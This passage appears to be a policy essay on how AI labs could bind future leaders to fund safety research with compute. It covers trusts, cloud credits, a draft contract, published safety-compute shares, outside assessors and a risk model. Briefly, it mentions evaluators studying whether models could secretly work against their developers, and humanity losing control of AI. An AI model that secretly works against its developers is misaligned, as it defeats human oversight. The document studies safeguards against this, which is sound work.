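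An AI company could repeat this mistake by setting up a safety trust and requiring its own board to approve each year's payments. A later board could then stop the spending without taking the money back, by approving nothing, while the company continued to advertise a growing trust. To avoid this, the company would need to give the trustees the power to pay researchers without further permission and a deadline for doing so.

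### Why compute is harder to ring-fence

An AI company can put cash into a safety trust much as a utility puts it into a decommissioning trust, and a new chief executive then has no right to it. Safety research is easier to fund than decommissioning in that the trustees can pay for it every year instead of guessing what a job will cost in forty years. However, nobody can inspect a research programme and certify that it is finished, as the NRC can with a reactor site, which makes research harder to fund in that respect.

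Compute differs from money in a trust because safety researchers and product teams usually share the same machines. A company divides computing time between them with scheduling software, and a manager can reassign the safety team's share to a product within hours. No money moves, and the only record may be a log that the company itself keeps. The safety team can't recover a lost week of computing time the way a trust can be repaid.

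A company also cannot save up compute the way a trust saves money, because chips lose value as better ones arrive, while money in a trust earns interest. Suppose a team needs 100 units of computing each year for five years, a unit costs $1 million today, and the price falls by 30% a year. Buying all five years' supply at today's price would cost $500 million, while buying each year's supply as needed would cost $277 million in total. Buying everything in advance to bind a successor would therefore use up an extra $223 million that could have paid for more research.

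A balancing account might help. If a lab owed its safety team 100 units of compute and supplied 70, it could pay the market price of the missing 30 into an outside trust. The lab would then have to pay for any chips its managers took from researchers. But the account would need a reliable record of how much compute the team received, and if chips were scarce, the money might not buy replacements in time.

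The lab could also prepay a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, for credits that an independent body would own and distribute to researchers. A later chief executive couldn't reassign the machines, because the provider would own them, and the provider's bills would show outsiders what researchers had used. The contract should prevent the lab from cancelling the credits or asking for a refund, because otherwise a successor could easily get the money back.

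Whether credits are for a fixed dollar amount or a fixed number of units determines who bears the risk of price changes. A $100 million credit that buys 100 units at today's price would buy only 50 if the price doubled. Credits for a fixed number of units protect researchers from price increases, but they are a bad bargain if prices fall. Neither kind guarantees that chips will be available when a team needs them unless the contract also reserves capacity.

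The provider also poses risks to the independent body. If the provider went bankrupt, the body could have to wait alongside other creditors over its unused credits, as FTX's grantees did. The provider might also favor the lab's interests over the body's. Amazon and Google, for example, both rent out computing power and own shares in Anthropic, so a body holding credits from Anthropic might do better with a different supplier.

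The biggest limitation of cloud credits is access to models. Researchers can use credits to study models that anyone can download, but much safety research requires a company's newest model before its release. The company may have good reason not to copy that model to outside machines, where someone could steal it, but a successor could also use security as an excuse to refuse. Credits can therefore replace only part of a lab's internal compute. For the rest, the company would have to guarantee separately that researchers can use the models and the machines that run them.

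For the part that credits can replace, the independent body could keep most of its money in cash and buy credits about a year ahead. It would then lose at most a year's supply if the provider failed, and it could benefit if prices fell.

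## Drafting a safety budget commitment: a worked example

A promise of compute inside a lab needs more detailed terms than a gift of cash or cloud credits, because the lab's managers still control the machines.

A hypothetical lab will use 1,000 units of compute in 2027, where a unit is what $1 million buys at the start of 2027. Its use doubles every year while the price of a unit falls by 30%, so its spending on compute rises from $1 billion in 2027 to $3.8 billion in 2031. About 4% of its compute goes to safety research. The founder wants safety recruits to believe that their team will get much more for five years, whoever is in charge. The lab therefore signs a contract with an independent research trust. The trust can sue if the lab breaks the contract, and the lab can't appoint or remove the trustees.

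| Clause | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Unit | Computing work, which a standard test measures for each type of chip. The machines must be able to run the lab's newest models. |
| Base | All the computing that goes into training, studying and running the lab's models and their successors, whoever owns the machines |
| Floor and schedule | Safety research gets at least 20% of the base in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 7% in 2030 and 5% in 2031, in every quarter of the year. The trust may take the market price in cash instead. |
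| Safety work | Research to find, understand or reduce ways in which AI models could cause serious harm. Routine monitoring, content filters and computer security don't count. A project that also serves a product counts for half. |
| Verifier | An auditor whom the trust appoints publishes the base and the safety share every quarter. The lab cannot redact either figure. |
| Shortfall | The lab pays the trust three times the market price of the missing compute. The trust holds $150 million of the lab's money as security. |
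| Suspension | The lab may suspend the floor for up to two quarters if it says so in advance and pays the trust twice the market price of the compute. |
| Amendment | A lasting cut needs the trustees' consent and takes effect two years after the lab publishes it. Loosening the definition of safety work counts as a cut. |
| Sale | Anyone who buys the lab or its models must first accept the contract. Otherwise the lab immediately owes the trust the cost of all remaining years. |

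### What a percentage measures

OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got old hardware, so the draft measures computing work instead of counting chips. A chip that works a quarter as fast as a new one counts for a quarter as much. The draft commits a share of the lab's total compute, so the commitment grows with the lab. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had in 2023, which became a smaller part of its total as the lab grew. The total in the draft includes compute used by customers, because otherwise the lab could reduce its commitment by relabeling research as product work. It also includes other companies' machines that run the lab's models, because otherwise the lab could reduce the total by having a cloud partner run them.

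The percentages that AI companies publish vary on all these points. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they divide their compute, and gave Anthropic's own figures. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

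Journalists disagree about what the 12% means. Mint reports that safety got 12% of the compute used by AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research of every kind used 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6% to 12% as "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. Mint's version is probably right, since Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and The Indian Express both agree with it.

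Even the 6% figure is weak evidence about a whole year. The economist Li Gan, who uses it to set up a model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), points out that it rests on best-effort labels for a single week. If research uses 100 units of compute one week and safety gets 6 of them, a training run that adds another 100 units the next week will halve safety's share to 3%, even though safety still gets 6 units. Business Today reports that Anthropic called its estimates conservative and noted that some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

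The 6% is also a share of research compute only. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. If research were exactly 73% of the total, safety would get about 4.4% of all compute. Nobody outside Anthropic can confidently convert this share into dollars, because the company's draft prospectus gave no total for safety spending.

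OpenAI's figure, by contrast, measures the compute overhead of monitoring. In August 2026, the company introduced a new system to monitor its riskiest work, and this system adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety work | Compute for AI research and development | One week in July 2026 |
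| Anthropic, 12% | Safety work, on most accounts | Compute for AI-driven research and development | The same week |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Monitoring | Compute cost of the work it monitors | From August 2026 |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, 20% | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |

The imaginary lab's definition of safety work leaves out monitoring for this reason. Suppose the lab monitors a quarter of its computing at OpenAI's rate. For every 1,000 units of other computing, monitoring would add 50, or 4.8% of the new total. If monitoring counted, the lab could almost meet its 5% floor for 2031 without doing any safety research. Monitoring may well prevent more harm than some research, but a lab that wants to keep using its AI agents already has good reason to pay for it.

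The rule that mixed projects count for half is crude. It will undervalue some safety research that happens to improve a product, and product managers will sometimes get the auditor to count half of a project that is really product work. But the rule is easy to apply, and it gives the lab less reason to relabel product work than counting mixed projects in full would.

### Could outside assessors check the figures?

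OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They will have access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Auditing a compute budget is not among their jobs, although their access sounds sufficient for it.

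Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers study what happens inside models during training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

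The assessors' access to staff would also be too narrow for a budget audit. A researcher whose manager refuses her request for compute may be the only person willing to tell an outsider. But if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

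Anthropic's plan comes closer to what the draft needs. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor measurements like the ones it published in September, which included the division of compute. It also let METR study how much AI is speeding up its research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could help other developers move faster, is a fair one for hiding research methods but a weak one for hiding a single percentage of a kind the company has already published.

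To check the draft's floor, an auditor would add up the lab's machines and cloud bills to find the base, then use the scheduling records to see how much of that computing the lab had labelled as safety research. It is harder to check whether the labels are accurate. The auditor could pick 200 hours of the labelled computing at random and ask independent researchers what each was for. If 30 turned out to be product work, a reported safety share of 20% would really be about 17%, give or take a percentage point. An accounting firm could do most of the counting, and an organisation like METR could judge the sample.

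### How large should the share be?

The best-known proposal is still to spend at least a third of research and development budgets on safety, which Bengio and colleagues repeated in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that the law should guarantee minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. As Gan describes the proposal, the safety research would have to be transparent, and the law would also limit which models a company could use for research and how much risk it could run each month. Guaranteeing customers a share leaves less compute for capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. If customers must get 40% and safety 10%, for example, capability research can have at most half.

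A third of research compute is less than a third of all compute. Suppose a lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, as in Gan's model. Safety then gets 9% of research compute. The lab can reach a third by moving compute from capability research until safety has 18% of all compute. If it takes the compute from customers instead, safety needs 25%, because total research compute also grows.

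Gan tries to calculate how much a given share would reduce the danger. The model starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. With the shares above, this takes 18 months, during which the lab's compute doubles every six months. Humanity might permanently lose control of AI at any point along the way, and the chance of this per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S).

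F is how capable the models are. The term h is the danger of operating models that capable for a month, while k is the danger of each further step in capability. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces all later danger. If s is the percentage of compute that safety gets, S grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s/5)].

With a safety share of 5%, the bracketed term equals 1 and S reaches 1.55 after 18 months, which reduces the danger to 21% of what it would have been with no safety knowledge. Almost tripling the share, to 14.8%, raises the bracketed term only to 1.36, because the square root gives diminishing returns and half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. The larger share reduces the danger to 12% instead of 21%.

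| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe, if it would otherwise be 75% |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8%, then 5% for roughly the last six months | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Each of the three larger budgets takes its extra compute from customers and reduces the value of their service by the same 11.5%. Spending early does better because what the lab learns early protects against everything that comes later. Withholding a given share of compute early also takes less value from customers, because the lab has less compute and weaker models at that point. Most of the benefit comes from changing the share once, which suits a contract.

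The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan set the speed of learning so that a year's pause at the start would reduce it to 40%. If the starting figure is 25%, the last schedule in the table reduces it to about 14%. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe starts at 97.9% and a constant share of 14.5% lowers it only to 96.8%. These results follow from one scenario, so a real lab cannot use them to determine how much risk its budget would remove.

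Gan also asks what a regulator loses by fixing a constant share before knowing how well safety research works. In ten of the thirteen sets of assumptions, safety research doesn't advance capability, and the loss is at most 0.15 percentage points. In the other three it does, and the loss can reach 5.9 points, because the policy then costs customers less than expected and the regulator could have asked for more safety. The small loss is measured against other constant shares, so it doesn't include the benefit of spending early. The model also assumes that the regulator can see and enforce the shares, and that nobody wants to break the rule. It can help a lab choose a schedule, but it doesn't show whether a successor will keep to it.

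### Spending early

The draft's floor falls as a percentage but still gives the safety team more compute every year.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's compute, in units | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Safety floor | 20% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Safety compute, in units | 200 | 300 | 400 | 560 | 800 |
| Cost | $200m | $210m | $196m | $192m | $192m |

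A constant share of 9% would cost about the same over the five years, but 35% of the spending would come in 2031, compared with 19% under the draft. The timing matters because the founder may leave. If she has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year, she would on average still be in charge for 54% of the spending under the draft, compared with 46% under a constant share. The draft's advantage is worth having, but almost half of the money would still depend on a successor.

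The trust can take cash instead of units because the safety team may not be able to use 200 units well in the first year. If the trust takes $50 million in place of 50 units in 2027 and spends it in 2029, it will get about 102 units. The trust shouldn't defer all its units, though, because early findings help later research and cloud machines can't replace access to unreleased models.

A more serious worry is that the safety share falls while the models become more dangerous. Early spending does so well in Gan's model partly because knowledge stays useful and the danger ends after 18 months. A real lab may find that methods for today's models don't work on those of 2031, so it matters that the 5% is only a minimum.

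### A minimum instead of a fixed amount

Economists have studied a similar problem in household saving. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers a person who expects to be tempted to spend too much, but who will also learn things about her needs that nobody else can verify. She can't respond to what she learns if she fixes her savings in advance, but she will give in to temptation if she leaves herself free. The paper finds that, under fairly general conditions, the best rule is a minimum amount of saving with complete freedom above it.

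Suppose a lab should spend $150 million on safety research in a quiet year and $300 million in a year when researchers discover a new danger, and both kinds of year are equally likely. Only the lab's managers know which kind of year it is, so the contract can't set a separate amount for each. A successor who is free to choose the budget spends 60% of what he should.

| Rule | Quiet year | Year with a new danger | Average error |
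|---|---|---|---|
| Successor decides | $90m | $180m | $90m |
| Exactly $225 million | $225m | $225m | $75m |
| At least $150 million | $150m | $180m | $60m |

The minimum works better here because the successor is only ever tempted to spend too little. If he wants to spend more than the minimum, the research is worth it even to him, so the contract doesn't need to prevent it. Any other fixed amount between $150 million and $300 million has the same average error of $75 million.

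However, a minimum can easily become the normal amount, as it did when British ministers aimed to hit their aid target almost exactly. In the example, the successor still spends $120 million too little when researchers discover a new danger. The trustees could set a higher minimum, but this would waste money in quiet years.

### A penalty for the least interested successor

The penalty has to deter even a chief executive who places no value on safety research, because the lab might someday have one. It also has to work when chips are scarce. Compute with a market price of $1 might then earn the lab $1.75, because customers are waiting and the lab can't simply buy more machines. The auditor will also miss some of what managers withhold. If it finds only 70%, the penalty on that 70% has to be correspondingly larger.

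| Who is in charge | What withholding $1 of compute gains | Penalty needed if the auditor finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, who values the research at $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.57 |
| Successor who values it at $0.20 | $0.80 | $1.14 |
| Successor who values it at nothing | $1.00 | $1.43 |
| The same successor when chips are scarce | $1.75 | $2.50 |

The draft sets the penalty at three times the market price, which is enough if the auditor finds at least 58% of the missing compute. If a manager withholds 5 of the 50 units due in a quarter of 2027 and the auditor finds all 5, the lab owes the trust $15 million. Because the penalty is tied to the market price, it rises when chips become more expensive.

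The $150 million deposit covers the penalty for supplying nothing for a whole quarter. If the lab went bankrupt, the deposit could pay for about nine months of research at the planned rate, provided the lab had deposited it while solvent. The trust returns the deposit only after auditing the last quarter of 2031, so the lab still has money to lose in the final year, when its reputation with the trust may no longer matter much to it.

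A judge might object to the multiple of three, because American and British courts can refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the harm it is meant to cover. The trust could argue that replacing the compute at market price would not make up for the delay or the loss of access to unreleased models, and that some breaches will go undetected. The lab's lawyers should write these reasons into the contract before the lab signs it, though a court may still reject them.

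### A costly way out

The lab should sometimes break the promise, for example because it might need every chip for a few weeks to repair a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people are using. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) models a government that appoints an independent central banker but can overrule him if it accepts a penalty. Without the penalty, his independence would mean nothing, but he might respond badly to a severe crisis if the government could never overrule him. The government does best when the penalty is high but not prohibitive. It then leaves him alone in normal times, and in a crisis he gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

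Under the draft, the lab can suspend the floor by paying the trust twice the market price of the compute, or $100 million for a quarter in 2027. A successor who could earn $87.5 million by selling those 50 units to customers would not suspend it, but a lab that would otherwise lose $200 million would. The trust could then buy other compute with the money and continue most of its research. If the trustees saw that the lab was about to suspend the floor, they might, like Lohmann's central banker, agree to a smaller temporary cut.

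The price of a suspension should be lower than the expected penalty for cheating. A manager who secretly withholds compute can expect to pay 2.1 times its market price, since the auditor finds 70% of it and the penalty is three times the market price. Announcing a suspension costs him slightly less, at twice the market price. This gives him a reason to announce it, and researchers then find out in time to make other plans.

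A lasting cut needs both the trustees' consent and two years' notice. Anthropic loosened its security standard about a week before first having to apply it, and a two-year notice period would have made such a late change pointless. The notice period also protects researchers if the trustees approve cuts too readily. Consent is needed because a successor could otherwise give notice on the first day and make the cut two years later. The trustees can still move compute between safety projects without delay.

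The clause on sales avoids the gap in BP's safety agreement at Texas City, which no longer bound a buyer by the time BP sold the refinery. If someone bought the imaginary lab at the end of 2028 and refused the contract, the lab would immediately owe the trust the cost of the last three years, about $580 million. The buyer could not escape by moving the models to its own machines, because the base follows the models. A change of chief executive without a sale needs no extra clause, because the contract binds the lab.

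### Nvidia's pledge

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $50 million a year in compute. A fixed sum avoids any argument over the base, but it doesn't grow with the company. The pledge's value to researchers will depend on the price at which Nvidia counts the compute. If a unit costs $1 million in the first year and the market price falls by 30% a year, $50 million buys 50 units in the first year and about 208 in the fifth. If Nvidia kept counting at the first year's price, researchers would get only 50 units in the fifth year, and the company could still truthfully report giving $50 million.

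Before relying on the pledge for a long project, a researcher should ask for a contract with an end date, a minimum number of units each year and reserved capacity on particular machines. She should also ask what happens to any compute that Nvidia doesn't supply. Under the draft, Nvidia would pay a penalty of $37.5 million for missing a whole quarter. If the compute goes to outside organisations, they can easily count what they receive, so they would need an auditor less than a team inside a lab would.

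The pledge may also be cheaper for Nvidia to keep than it would be for an AI company that has to buy its chips. When Nvidia has chips to spare, giving away $50 million of compute costs it only what it spends making and running the machines. But when it can sell every chip it makes, it loses a sale for each one it gives away. A new chief executive would be most tempted to cut the pledge then, which is also when researchers would find it hardest to buy replacement compute.
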